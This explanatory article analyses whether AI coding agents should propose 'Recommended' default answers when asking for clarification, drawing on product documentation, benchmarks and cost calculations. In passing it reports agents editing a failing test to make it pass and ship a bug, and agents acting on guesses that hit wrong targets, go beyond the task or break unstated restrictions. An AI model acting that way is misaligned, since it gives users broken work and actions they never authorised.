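# Should AI agents propose default answers when they ask people for clarification?

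## What it means to propose a default answer

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run commands and change things as well as write text. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which can allow more than one reading or leave a choice open. The agent can then fill the gap itself and carry on, or it can ask the person a clarifying question. Many agents now ask the question and also propose a default answer to it. The default may be an option labelled "Recommended", a box already filled in, or a statement of what the agent will do unless somebody objects.

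A default answer lets a person reply with a keystroke instead of having to think one through. But because agreeing is so easy, they may accept an assumption they never made. No study seems to have isolated how a "Recommended" label affects people's replies when an agent asks for clarification, so most of the evidence comes from research on preselected options, survey wording and machine advice.

Coding agents show the practice most clearly because their makers have built special tools for asking questions. The blog post *Structured Input Showdown* (2026) describes how agents used to print a numbered list in the chat and rely on the person to type a valid number, while a few now open a small form with clickable options.

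### One gap, five ways of handling it

*Let a Codex skill raise a modal*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an example in which someone tells Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get the tests passing. One test expects an order total of $42, but the code now produces $46.20. Either the code is broken or the test is out of date, and the agent can make the test pass by changing either one. In the post, it edits the test and ships the bug, because only the person knows the right total and the repository (the project's files and their history) doesn't contain it.

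The agent made a silent assumption there, filling the gap without asking or saying so. Suppose a more forthcoming agent leans towards $46.20 because it is exactly ten percent more than $42, which looks like a new tax or service charge. It could involve the person in five ways.

- An open question, which the person answers in their own words: "The test expects $42 and the code gives $46.20. What should the total be?"
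- Neutral options, with none marked, selected or favoured in the wording: "Which total is right? $42, and I fix the code; or $46.20, and I update the test."
- The same options with one marked: "$46.20, and I update the test (Recommended)" now stands at the top.
- A preselected or prefilled answer: the cursor already rests on $46.20, or a text box already contains it, and pressing Enter accepts it.
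- An assumption that the agent acts on and reports: it updates the test and closes with "I assumed the new total of $46.20 is correct."

An open question reveals the least about the agent's guess, but it takes the person the most effort to answer. It doesn't reliably get a better answer, though. According to the forum post, people scroll past questions in chat or reply with "a vague half-sentence" that the agent can't act on.

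Neutral options fix that, but whoever writes the list assumes that it includes the right answer. If the shop meant to add five percent, the right total is $44.10 and both options are wrong. It is therefore important to include a free-text "other" choice, which lets the person write an answer the agent did not list.

Neutral wording is also harder to write than it seems. *Ask User Tool*, Google's documentation for the question tool in Gemini CLI (its coding agent for the terminal), includes a sample question that offers two databases and marks neither as the default. But the description of PostgreSQL begins with the word "Powerful", while SQLite is described only as a library that implements a database engine. Google presumably didn't mean to steer anyone, but a reader who knows neither product would still have a fair idea of which one to pick.

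A programmer can also preselect an answer without meaning to. Arch Linux's manual page *kitten-ask(1)* (2025) describes a small program, unrelated to AI, that asks people questions in a terminal window. Pressing Enter selects the default choice, and if the programmer names no default, the program uses "yes" for a yes/no question and the first item for a list. If an agent's interface works this way, putting the recommended option first also preselects it, so the person sees an option that is both labeled as recommended and already selected.

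Acting on an assumption and reporting it is the only one of these ways in which the agent needs no reply. OpenAI's *Collaboration Style* (2026), a set of instructions for Codex that appears in an April 2026 copy of its public code, tells the model not to ask about missing information but to make a sensible assumption, continue, and state the assumption briefly in its final message. The instructions also have the model voice provisional suggestions as it works, and they add, "If the user does not react to a proposed suggestion, consider it accepted." A person can object to "I'll assume $46.20 is right" in one sentence before the agent continues, but objecting after the agent has finished may mean undoing whatever it built on that total.

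### Facts on file, facts in someone's head, and preferences

How much a default answer can help depends on what is missing. Sometimes the agent could look up the missing fact. For example, if the repository's history includes a colleague's note explaining why they added a ten percent service charge last Tuesday, the agent doesn't need to ask about the charge. OpenAI's *plan prompt*, which governs Codex in plan mode (where it may read files and run tests but not edit the project), has the heading "explore first, ask second" and forbids questions that the model could answer from the repository or the system. Even with a default answer, such a question leaves the agent's work to a person who may not know what is in the files.

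Other facts are known only to the person, so the agent can't find them by searching. For example, the history might show the change but not the reason for it, which is that the client agreed to the new price over the phone.

The rest are preferences. If $46.20 is right, the agent could write the new number into the test, which is quick, or have the test calculate the total from the tax rate, which will still work when the rate next changes. Both are correct, and which is better depends on how long the person plans to keep the project and how much they care about tidy tests.

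A gap can become a different kind of gap as the agent works, because a fact that should be on file may turn out to exist only in someone's memory. The forum post assumes that the $42 question can be answered only from memory, but a careful agent would read the history before accepting that.

These distinctions matter because "wrong default" has different meanings for facts and preferences. The customer owes either $42 or $46.20, regardless of what the person clicks. If the shop never introduced a charge and the person accepts $46.20, that is a false acceptance, meaning the person has accepted a default answer that does not match the facts or their own preference. Each such customer pays $4.20 too much until somebody notices the error, which they can do by checking a price list or a contract.

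When a question is about a preference, such as how a person likes their tests written, there is no record to check the default answer against. The default is wrong if the person would have chosen something else, but what they would have chosen can depend on when and how they choose. They might pick one option from a neutral list, another after ten minutes' thought, and another after a year of maintaining the tests. Worse, someone with no view before the question may well have one after it. If they later say they're happy with the result, the default may have matched a preference they already had or created a new one.

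A researcher can count false acceptances of factual defaults against an answer key, but for preferences she needs a comparison group that sees the same options unmarked. Suppose 50 of 100 people choose the calculated test from a neutral list, and 70 of 100 choose it when the agent marks it as recommended. The label seems to have moved about 20 people in the hundred, but she can't tell from these figures which 20, or whether they are worse off. Some may have had a good reason to follow the label, since the agent has read the whole project and its recommendation may reflect something they didn't know. The shift is evidence of harm only if there is also some reason to think that these people knew what they wanted better than the agent did.

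The label "Recommended" suits questions about preferences better than questions of fact. An agent can recommend a way of writing tests based on what the person has told it about the project. If the question is how much a customer owes, the agent can only guess that it's $46.20, so "most likely" would be a more accurate label.

### What current tools do

The main coding agents use similar forms. The limits in the table come from documentation by Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and by Google. The limits for Codex come from its plan prompt and from the specification that Shijie Rao's *Feat: request user input tool* (2026) added to the code in January.

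| Agent | Questions at a time | Options per question | Free-text exit | Rule about recommending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | "Other" row or notes field | Conditional: if the model recommends an option, it goes first with a label |
| Codex (January 2026) | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 (Rao), 2 to 4 (plan prompt) | "Other", if the model includes it | Recommended option first, with a label |
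| Gemini CLI | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | Separate free-text question type | None in the documentation |

Codex has the firmest rule. Its plan prompt instructs the model to offer mutually exclusive options "+ a recommended default" for preferences and trade-offs. If no answer comes, the model should proceed with the recommended option and record it as an assumption. Rao's specification applies to any question with options, including one about the order total. The model should put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, and the specification doesn't cover cases where the model has nothing to recommend. The model can avoid recommending an option only by treating the question as free-form, in which case it should list no options.

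Claude Code's rule calls for the same placement and label, but only when the model recommends a particular option, according to *Tool Description*, an unofficial copy of the instructions that version 2.1.47 gave the model. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses nearly identical wording. Anthropic's documentation for developers does not mention the label, and the sample question in Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* offers a summary or a detailed answer without favouring either. Whatever the model proposes, Anthropic lets the person type a different answer, and by default the question stays open until they reply.

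In both Anthropic's format and Rao's, an option has a label and a description but no separate field for whether the model recommends it. The model marks a recommended option by writing a word into the label, so a developer who wanted to hide that mark or study its effect would have to search the text for it.

Gemini CLI comes closest to offering neutral options, apart from the adjective "Powerful". It also provides yes/no questions and free-text questions, and a free-text field can include a placeholder such as "e.g., my-awesome-app". A placeholder is weaker than a prefilled answer because it only gives an example of a reply. But a placeholder such as "e.g., 46.20" still shows the person the agent's number before they have thought of their own. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026), which announced the question tool, slightly overstates its benefit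 by presenting it as a replacement for guessing what the user wants, since an agent that offers a list has already guessed which answers are worth listing.

The person also may not see the question as the designer wrote it. *Structured Input Showdown* reports one developer's trial of the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on a project that required twelve questions with fixed wording. The models rewrote them. Claude Code shortened long descriptions, and Codex often cut a paragraph down to a label. This was a single informal trial in April 2026, but it suggests that instructing a model to word the options evenly does not guarantee that it will. A model could easily reduce a careful account of the $42 problem to "Update test (Recommended)" and "Fix code".

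The makers disagree more about whether an agent should still ask when it has a plausible default answer. OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the documentation for another agent, reserves questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user" and excludes anything the agent can settle with a sensible default. An earlier revision of the Codex plan prompt, titled *prompt*, instead told the model to ask whenever several approaches were reasonable and the trade-offs meaningful, even if it could assume a default, unless the user had already said something like "Use your best judgement". Under the Codex rule, the person with the failing test would hear that there were two ways to write it and get a recommendation, while under OpenClaw's rule they might never hear about the choice.

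OpenAI's policy also varies by mode. Plan mode leans towards asking, but in February 2026 OpenAI made the question tool unavailable in the default mode and instructed the model to work from assumptions there. The change is recorded in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of the Codex code, and the forum post is a protest against it. So the same person with the same $42 test could get a form with a labelled option or a line in a closing report, depending on the mode. GitHub (2026) also introduced its question tool for Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, as part of a plan mode, and listed confirming assumptions among the tool's uses.

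### Why a person might accept the wrong answer

A default effect is the tendency to choose an option more often when it is preselected. Suppose the right total is $42. If people accept $46.20 more often when the agent has preselected it, that is a default effect, whatever the cause. Several habits of mind could produce this effect, or could lead people to accept $46.20 even when it isn't preselected.

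Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it. A person who tries to work out the total with 46.20 already in the box may stop adjusting away from that figure too soon.

Automation bias means following a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence would have given a better answer. For example, someone half remembers that a shop dropped its service charge, but defers to the agent because it has read all the code.

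Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement or proposed answer whatever its content. An acquiescent person who is asked "Is $46.20 right?" says yes, and would also have said yes to $42. Until a revision in January 2026, OpenAI's plan prompt had the model include a "Confirm my understanding" question in every round, which invited this sort of reply.

Satisficing means giving the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A person who does this reads the top option, finds it plausible and doesn't read the next.

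The log records an accepted $46.20 in all of these cases, and also when a person checked the price list and found that the agent was right. We need an experiment to tell these cases apart. For instance, moving $42 to the top of the list should change the satisficer's answer, while the person who defers to the machine will still choose the labeled answer.

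## What a default saves and what it risks, in numbers

An agent has to decide whether to ask before it decides what to recommend. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a method for this, which is to calculate the value of information, or the expected gain from deciding after hearing an answer instead of now. A question is worth asking if that gain outweighs the time and effort it takes.

In the failing test example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that $46.20 is the right total, and a wrong total takes the person five minutes to find and undo. If the agent acts without asking, the person loses an average of 30 seconds (10% of 300). A correct answer would prevent that loss, so the agent should ask only if answering takes less than 30 seconds. If the agent is only 60% sure, the limit rises to 120 seconds.

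How much harm a mistake would do matters as much as how unsure the agent is. An agent that is 99% sure should still take four minutes of someone's time with a question if a mistake would waste their whole working day. But however unsure it is, it shouldn't ask when the answer can't change what it does. For example, an agent that has no idea which colleague raised the price shouldn't ask if it would make the same edit either way.

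### Letting a model do the sum

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a procedure that a language model can run at each turn. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts how a user with each of those wishes would reply, and it revises its probabilities for each predicted reply. Then it compares how well its best action would do after the reply, on average, with how well its best action would do now. The difference is the value of the question, and the rule is:

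net value = value of information − cost of one question

The model asks the question with the highest net value and repeats this until no question has a net value above zero. Then it acts.

The procedure considers only yes/no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. The imagined user therefore picks from a list, much as people do in Claude Code or Codex, but no option is marked as recommended. The calculation doesn't account for users who accept a wrong option because it is convenient.

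Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both far behind today's models. The models had to guess which of 100 animals was the answer, diagnose one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predict which flight a user would prefer, and shop for users whose requests had details removed. The reward for a correct diagnosis was ten times the reward for a correct animal. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after a rival method had stopped at its fixed confidence level. The procedure matched or beat the best rival method in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, even though the researchers had tuned the rival methods by hand.

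The procedure did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In one comparison, which mixed animals and diseases, the researchers tried five penalties. The procedure's biggest lead, 1.36 points, came at the middle penalty of 0.05. At 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28 for the best rival, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored zero. Presumably the model overestimated how much the answers would help and kept asking, which would be a particular problem for a person who hates interruptions.

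The result also depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. They were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. A model may be uncertain because the request is vague or because the model predicts badly. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates these sources of uncertainty, which seems right, since the person can clarify only what they meant.

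### When the person can correct the agent afterwards

So far, we have assumed that the agent's action is final. In practice, people often see what the agent did and object, so acting can also produce information. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, with a method called REVOIR. It estimates how well the agent would do by asking and then acting on the answer, and how well it would do by acting now and trying again if the user corrects it. It then subtracts a penalty for the messages from each estimate and picks the option with the higher result.

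The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing a user who knew which meaning was intended. In one version of the test, the agent's answer ended the conversation, while in the other the user could reject the answer and correct it. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR asked between 1.9 and 5.6 questions when its answer was final, depending on how many words the user was willing to read and write. When the user could correct the answer, questions and corrections together came to between two and four. Correctness was about the same, at 0.54 to 0.55 out of 1 when the answer was final and 0.56 to 0.57 when the user could correct it. Every other method tested needed more clarification once corrections were possible, because none could account for the possibility that a correction might take less effort than a question.

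One of these rivals was a version of REVOIR that asked whichever question would reduce its uncertainty most, whether or not the answer would improve the result. When answers were final, it asked up to nine questions and still did slightly worse than REVOIR did with five or six.

REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

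These results support acting and reporting the assumption when a correction is easy. But the simulated user compares each answer with the intended one, and a person reading "I assumed the new total of $46.20 is correct" at the end of a long report may not. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user and report that the method still worked, but they leave tests with real users to later work. Timing also matters, because the person with the failing test can reverse the edit in seconds this afternoon, but not after the shop has sent out a month of invoices.

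### How often agents ask now

Left to themselves, agents mostly act without asking. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models, working as chat assistants, 500 requests that each lacked a crucial detail, and another model scored the replies. The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% because they almost never asked, while the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. These scores aren't the share of requests on which a model asked, since a reply loses four points out of ten if it asks about something other than the most important missing detail. The researchers also concede that an experienced user may know that a request is vague and prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

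The improvement in chat doesn't seem to have carried over to agents that carry out tasks. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that see through a camera the user wears and do things for the user on websites, such as finding a product like the one on the table. In 28 of the tasks, the request could refer to more than one thing in view. The instructions listed asking a question as an available action, and the reply to the first question would have resolved the ambiguity. Six models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, attempted these tasks as the video played and asked a question in 3 of 168 runs.

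The four strongest models asked nothing in 109 of their runs and still succeeded in 75 of them, or about 69%. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 78 of these models' successes and found that in 69 the agent had made its choice while at least two readings were still open, which success rates alone would not show. The models asked more on longer tasks that combined several kinds of change, but not consistently. Gemini obtained a reply on 26 of 68 such tasks and DeepSeek on 9.

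Guessing is more worrying when mistakes can do serious damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on routine jobs in running live software, such as deleting old branches of a project. It varied how clearly the instruction described the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it hit a wrong target or went further than necessary. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would do wide damage. An agent that weighed the value of information would have asked much more often in those cases, because an answer is worth more when it can prevent a larger loss.

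More reasoning doesn't fix this by itself. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked for less clarification when its reasoning effort was set higher. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to check whether it was answering the right question.

Training and product design seem to help more. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes a coding system that separates detecting missing information from writing the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of software problems with details removed, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent. According to a summary of the paper, an agent given the full descriptions solved 70.8%, so the system made up most of the difference. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to ask questions did so on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those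 with clear instructions.

The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and context. How often the agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. This fits with OpenAI's removal of the question tool from Codex's default mode, since the same model can ask or stay silent depending on its harness.

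Huang and colleagues also found that agents' questions seldom addressed missing or unclear restrictions. When a request omitted what the agent must not do or stated it unclearly, agents still completed the task almost as often, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. The researchers estimate that even full answers to the questions agents did ask would have left most of these violations in place. An agent can hardly ask about a rule if nothing suggests that the rule exists, so calculations about the best way to ask apply only to gaps the agent has noticed.

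### Adding a default answer

Neither Dong's procedure nor REVOIR includes a default answer that the person might wrongly accept. Adding one to the calculation requires six quantities. The values below are made up to show how the quantities interact, and the times measure the person's time in seconds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's guess is right | 0.9 or 0.6 |
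| a | Cost of accepting the default answer | 5 |
| r | Cost of rejecting it and giving the right answer | 35 |
| q | Cost of answering a neutral question | 30 |
| f | Rate of false acceptance when the default is wrong | 0.4 |
| L | Loss from a wrong answer | Varies |

Rejecting the default costs slightly more than answering a neutral question, because the person has to read the suggestion and decide against it first. The expected costs are:

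- acting without asking, if nobody corrects the result: (1 − p)L
- asking a neutral question, if the person answers correctly: q
- asking with a default answer: p·a + (1 − p)[f(a + L) + (1 − f)r]

The last formula covers three outcomes. If the default is right, the person spends five seconds accepting it. If it is wrong and they accept it anyway, they spend the same five seconds and later face the consequences of the mistake. If it is wrong and they notice, they spend 35 seconds correcting it.

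When the agent is right nine times out of ten, offering a default takes an average of 6.8 + 0.04L seconds, where L is the number of seconds a mistake would waste. Acting without asking takes an average of 0.1L seconds. The agent therefore loses the least time by acting if a mistake would waste less than about 113 seconds, offering a default if it would waste between 113 and 580 seconds, and asking a neutral question if it would waste more.

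When the agent is right only six times out of ten, the default takes 12.2 + 0.16L seconds. It is the best choice only when L is between about 51 and 111 seconds, a range of one minute, down from nearly eight.

| Loss from a mistake | p | Act | Default answer | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.9 | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 0.9 | 360 | 151 | 30 |
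| 1 minute | 0.6 | 24 | 22 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 0.6 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 0.6 | 1,440 | 588 | 30 |

A neutral question removes the whole expected loss of (1 − p)L, while a question with a default removes only 60% of it in this example, because people catch only that share of wrong defaults. The default is still the better choice when mistakes are small, because it saves 25 seconds whenever the agent is right. But if a wrong total would waste an hour of someone's time, that saving doesn't make up for the 4% of cases in which a wrong total gets through.

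The table also shows how overconfidence wastes time. Suppose a mistake wastes five minutes and the agent estimates that it is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. It will offer a default and expect this to take 19 seconds of the person's time on average. The actual average is 60 seconds, twice that of a neutral question.

The rate of false acceptance, f, matters just as much. With p at 0.9, cutting f from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the default the best choice for any mistake that wastes between about 1.5 and 37 minutes. If f rises to 0.8, that range shrinks to about 4.7 to 5.1 minutes, and if f is slightly higher still, the default is never the best choice.

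Lowering f takes more of the person's time, because they have to check the default. Someone who accepts $46.20 in five seconds hasn't opened the price list. Suppose they spend 20 seconds before accepting anything, and f falls to 0.1. The default is then the best choice when a mistake wastes between about 237 and 865 seconds. On average, careful acceptance takes more time overall than quick acceptance when a mistake wastes little time, and much less when a mistake wastes an hour. The best layout for a question may therefore depend on the stakes, with a quick keystroke for minor choices and something slower for prices.

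### If neutral questions go wrong too

The calculation so far favours neutral questions because it assumes that they always get the right answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only told to ask either asked on every request or asked vague questions that didn't bring out the missing information. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small model that asked questions on behalf of agents doing simulated customer service. Before training, it asked 4.2 times per task, and the agents succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 15.4% with no questions. After the researchers trained it to ask questions whose answers pointed towards the user's real goal, it asked 1.3 times per task and success rose to 17.8%.

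A question can therefore take up the person's time and leave the agent where it started. Suppose one neutral question in five gets nothing better than the kind of "vague half-sentence" criticized in the forum post, and the agent falls back on its guess. The expected time for a neutral question becomes q + 0.2(1 − p)L. The value of L above which the neutral question beats the default then doubles, from 580 to 1,160 seconds when p is 0.9 and from 111 to about 223 when p is 0.6. If neutral questions fail as often as people accept wrong defaults, they never beat defaults, because they let through just as many mistakes and take longer to answer.

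People can also pick the wrong option from a neutral list, because they misread it or because the right total of $44.10 isn't there. Unlike mistakes from accepting a wrong default, these errors don't become rarer as the agent's guesses improve. Suppose 4% of neutral questions end this way. If the agent is right 90% of the time, its defaults also lead to mistakes in 4% of cases, so the neutral question takes longer without being more accurate. If the agent is right only 60% of the time, its defaults lead to mistakes in 16% of cases, and the neutral question still saves time overall when a mistake wastes more than about two and a half minutes.

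The argument for neutral questions is strongest when the agent is often wrong. If the agent is usually right, a designer should find out how well people answer a neutral question before assuming it is the safe choice.

### Putting real times into the sum

Whether a given tool should offer defaults depends on its real values for a, r and q, and the studies that use the value of information don't provide them. Dong and colleagues assumed a fixed penalty for every question, tried several values for it, and described modelling mental effort accurately as an open research problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based the penalty on word count. In their main tests, a message carries no penalty until it exceeds the number of words the user is willing to read or write, and after that the penalty rises with length.

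Counting words makes sense as a measure of effort in conversation, but it works poorly for forms. Someone who presses Enter to accept $46.20 writes nothing, and neither does someone who spends three minutes checking a contract before clicking $42. Both replies count as equal effort by this measure, even though a default is meant to save the extra time the second person spent.

Makers of coding agents could get better figures by recording when a form appears and when the reply arrives. They would need to mark the recommended option for some people and show others the same options unmarked, since agents probably recommend an answer more often when the question is easy. They would also need to separate time spent thinking from time spent away from the desk. Even then, the times for rejecting a default would come only from people who noticed something wrong, and they may be quicker or more knowledgeable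 than the rest.

Interruptions are harder to measure and may matter more. A person who has left the agent running and is writing an email must stop, remember what the agent was doing, answer, and find their place again. A default shortens only the answering step, so most of the disruption remains.

Suppose p is 0.9 and the interruption adds 60 seconds to each of a, r and q. A neutral question then takes 90 seconds, and a default takes an average of 66.8 + 0.04L seconds. Acting without asking takes the least time on average if a mistake wastes less than 900 seconds, and the neutral question takes the least if a mistake wastes more. The default is never the best choice here. With these values, that is true whenever an interruption adds more than 28 seconds, or more than about 15 seconds if the agent is right only 60% of the time.

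This suggests that defaults are most useful to someone who is already watching the agent work. If the agent has to interrupt someone who is doing something else, its question should be important enough to justify a proper answer. The agent can also save up questions and ask them together. The forms in Claude Code and Gemini CLI hold up to four, and if four questions share a 60-second interruption, each accounts for only 15 seconds. With p at 0.9, the default then takes the least time on average again for mistakes that waste between about six and ten minutes.

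## How the agent picks its options and its recommendation

A default saves more time than it wastes only if the agent's recommendation is right often enough, which depends on how the agent chooses it. The model identifies missing information, generates possible answers, ranks them and marks the top one as its recommendation.

Researchers often give these steps to separate programs. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a small model to rate the clarity of programming requests on a four-point scale. If a request is too vague, a second model writes questions, and the first model rates the request again after the person replies. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) adds a step in which a model labels missing information as either a fact or a choice that belongs to the user. Colours, delivery speeds and refund methods count as choices. An order number that only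 the customer knows and a policy rule in the company's wiki both count as facts, so the agent still has to work out which missing facts it could look up.

An agent can rank its questions as well as its answers. In one method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested, the model drafts several questions and a judge model picks one. The judge has instructions to prefer specific, answerable questions that narrow down what the user meant. It has no instructions about wording that favours one answer, so it could easily pick a leading question.

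A coding agent uses the same model and the same files to decide that information is missing, what the possible answers are and which one is best. According to Anthropic, Claude writes both the question and the options, and the developer's application only displays them and returns the reply. Claude also adds the "(Recommended)" label.

The recommendation therefore usually repeats the guess that the agent would have acted on. In the failing test example, the ten percent difference makes the agent lean towards $46.20. It would update the test if it couldn't ask, so when it can ask, it lists "$46.20, and I update the test (Recommended)" first. The person can now object, which is an improvement, but the agent has no more evidence than before. If the ten percent comes from a bug that applies an old surcharge, the recommendation is wrong, just as updating the test without asking would have been.

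The agent might, however, recommend something more cautious than it would have done alone, such as leaving the test as it is until someone checks the price. Writing out the alternatives might also make it reconsider. But the labelling rules in Codex and Claude Code don't require the agent to be more cautious or to reconsider.

A sensible agent also asks mostly when it is unsure, so its recommendations should be wrong more often than its guesses in general. Suppose its guesses are right 90% of the time overall. In 80% of cases it is confident, acts without asking, and is right 96% of the time. In the other 20% it asks, and its best guess must then be right only 66% of the time. Someone who knows from the agent's finished work that it is usually right will therefore trust its recommendations too much.

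### What agents fill in when nobody decides

If agents recommend what they would otherwise have guessed, the choices they make when left to decide give some idea of what they will recommend. In *Nobody asked for it*, Schipper (2026) gave 23 models three small programming tasks that left most decisions open, for 266 runs in total. The tasks were to build a service for storing bookmarks, each with a URL, a title and optional tags; a file converter; and a library for connecting to an unreliable web service. Every agent started in an empty folder without any of Schipper's personal settings, so it had no existing project to copy.

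In 69 of the 83 runs of the bookmark task, the agent added a "createdAt" field, which would normally hold the date and time when someone saved the bookmark. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the fields in the request. Schipper also compared pairs of runs to separate a model's own habits from conventions that most programmers follow. A model has a habit of its own if two of its runs agree more often than runs of different models do. Each family of models favoured a recognisable set of tools.

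A date field is harmless, and many people would want one. An agent's habits matter more when it labels the resulting choices as recommendations. A person who sees "(Recommended)" next to a database will probably assume that the agent chose it to suit their project. But in an empty folder the agent has no project to base the choice on, and another model might have recommended a different database.

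Some habits also cause trouble only because so many people receive the same suggestion. In Schipper's *Why AI gives everyone the same name* (2026), 19 models suggested names for projects in 505 runs, and nine of them agreed on names like Ledgerly. The number of repositories called Ledgerly on GitHub, the site where many programmers publish their code, rose from 10 to 803. Ledgerly may suit an accounting program, but people generally want a name that others aren't using, so an agent that recommends the most typical answer will do badly on this sort of preference.

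An agent can also fill in a fact out of habit. Iain (2026), in *Why is 2024-01-15T10:30:00Z in 138,000 GitHub files?*, traced that timestamp to Claude 4, which writes it when it doesn't know the date. This is a silent assumption, and it would also be a poor default answer, because a date field prefilled with 10:30 on 15 January 2024 looks as if somebody looked it up. An empty field would at least show that the date is missing.

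When an agent asked a question before building anything, Schipper always replied, "Choose whatever you think is best and build it." This kept the comparison fair, and many real users presumably answer similarly. The agent then acts on its own guess, as it does when someone accepts a recommended option without reading the others.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

Neutral options depend on the agent's guesses too, because the agent writes the list. Anthropic warns developers that Claude's options "won't always cover what users want". *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures on how often this happens. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, covers operations research, which uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and factory schedules. A missing rule can change the whole calculation. For example, a courier who must return to the depot needs a different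 route from one who can finish anywhere.

The researchers started with 100 fully described planning problems and split each into separate facts. They left the business setting and the numbers visible, and hid about half of the remaining facts that couldn't be inferred from these. For example, a figure of 15,000 available production hours already implies a limit, but a demand for 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory must meet it exactly or can deliver some of them late. This produced 178 hidden requirements, between one and five per problem. They classed 158 of these as core, because missing one could change the problem or make the calculation seriously wrong.

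The agent then questions a simulated user, which has the hidden facts but answers only what the agent asks. The conversation ends when the agent declares it is ready to build the mathematical model, or after 20 turns. Another language model judges which of the hidden requirements the agent identified. Ge and colleagues ran each problem five times and compared three ways of asking, all with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

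| Way of asking | Runs that recovered all core requirements | Questions per run | Silent assumptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 47.2% | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| Three options, no exit | 44.7% | 2.40 | 0.77 |
| Three options plus free-text exit | 50.6% | 2.35 | 0.69 |

Lists of options that also allowed a free-text answer did slightly better than open questions and needed about a quarter fewer questions. Lists without a free-text answer did slightly worse than open questions. The advantage didn't hold for other models. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both scored about five or six points lower with lists that allowed a free-text answer than with open questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.3% either way. So the benchmark gives no general reason to prefer lists to open questions, but an agent that does offer a list should allow a free-text answer.

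In 132 of 1,129 audited choices, or about 12%, none of the three listed options fitted, and the simulated user wrote a correction. In the version without this exit, the user had to pick the closest option, and the agent couldn't tell that answer from a correct one. Ge and colleagues point out that the 132 cases don't measure how much the exit helps, because an agent may ask different questions in each version.

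The agent never marked an option as recommended, so OR-Clarify can't show how a default affects the reply. But all three options were wrong in 132 of DeepSeek's 1,129 lists. If it had recommended one option from every list, at most about 88% of its recommendations could have been right, even with perfect ranking.

Real people may also use the exit less reliably than the simulated user, which compares each option with facts it already has. If the right total is $44.10, a busy shop owner who sees $42 and $46.20 might decide the recommended one is close enough, or assume the agent knows about a charge they've forgotten.

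The benchmark's scoring also doesn't distinguish leading questions from neutral ones. An agent gets credit for explicitly checking an assumption, so "Every route returns to the depot, right?" can score as well as "Do the routes return to the depot?" That is fair with this simulated user, which gives the same answer to both, but the leading version is riskier with a person who tends to agree.

Ge and colleagues had more success helping the agent notice gaps. Their method, InterOPT, keeps a running list of unsettled points, drafts three questions about them, and picks one, prioritizing those that could change the plan's goal or rules. With options and an exit, InterOPT recovered all core requirements in 67.5% of runs. This fell to 56.4% without the running list, but only to 61.5% without the step that drafts and compares questions. However, InterOPT asked ten questions per run, about four times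 as many as the ordinary agent. Few people would answer ten questions with equal care, and with that many they would be most tempted to accept whichever option is labeled "(Recommended)".

### Whether the agent knows how good its guess is

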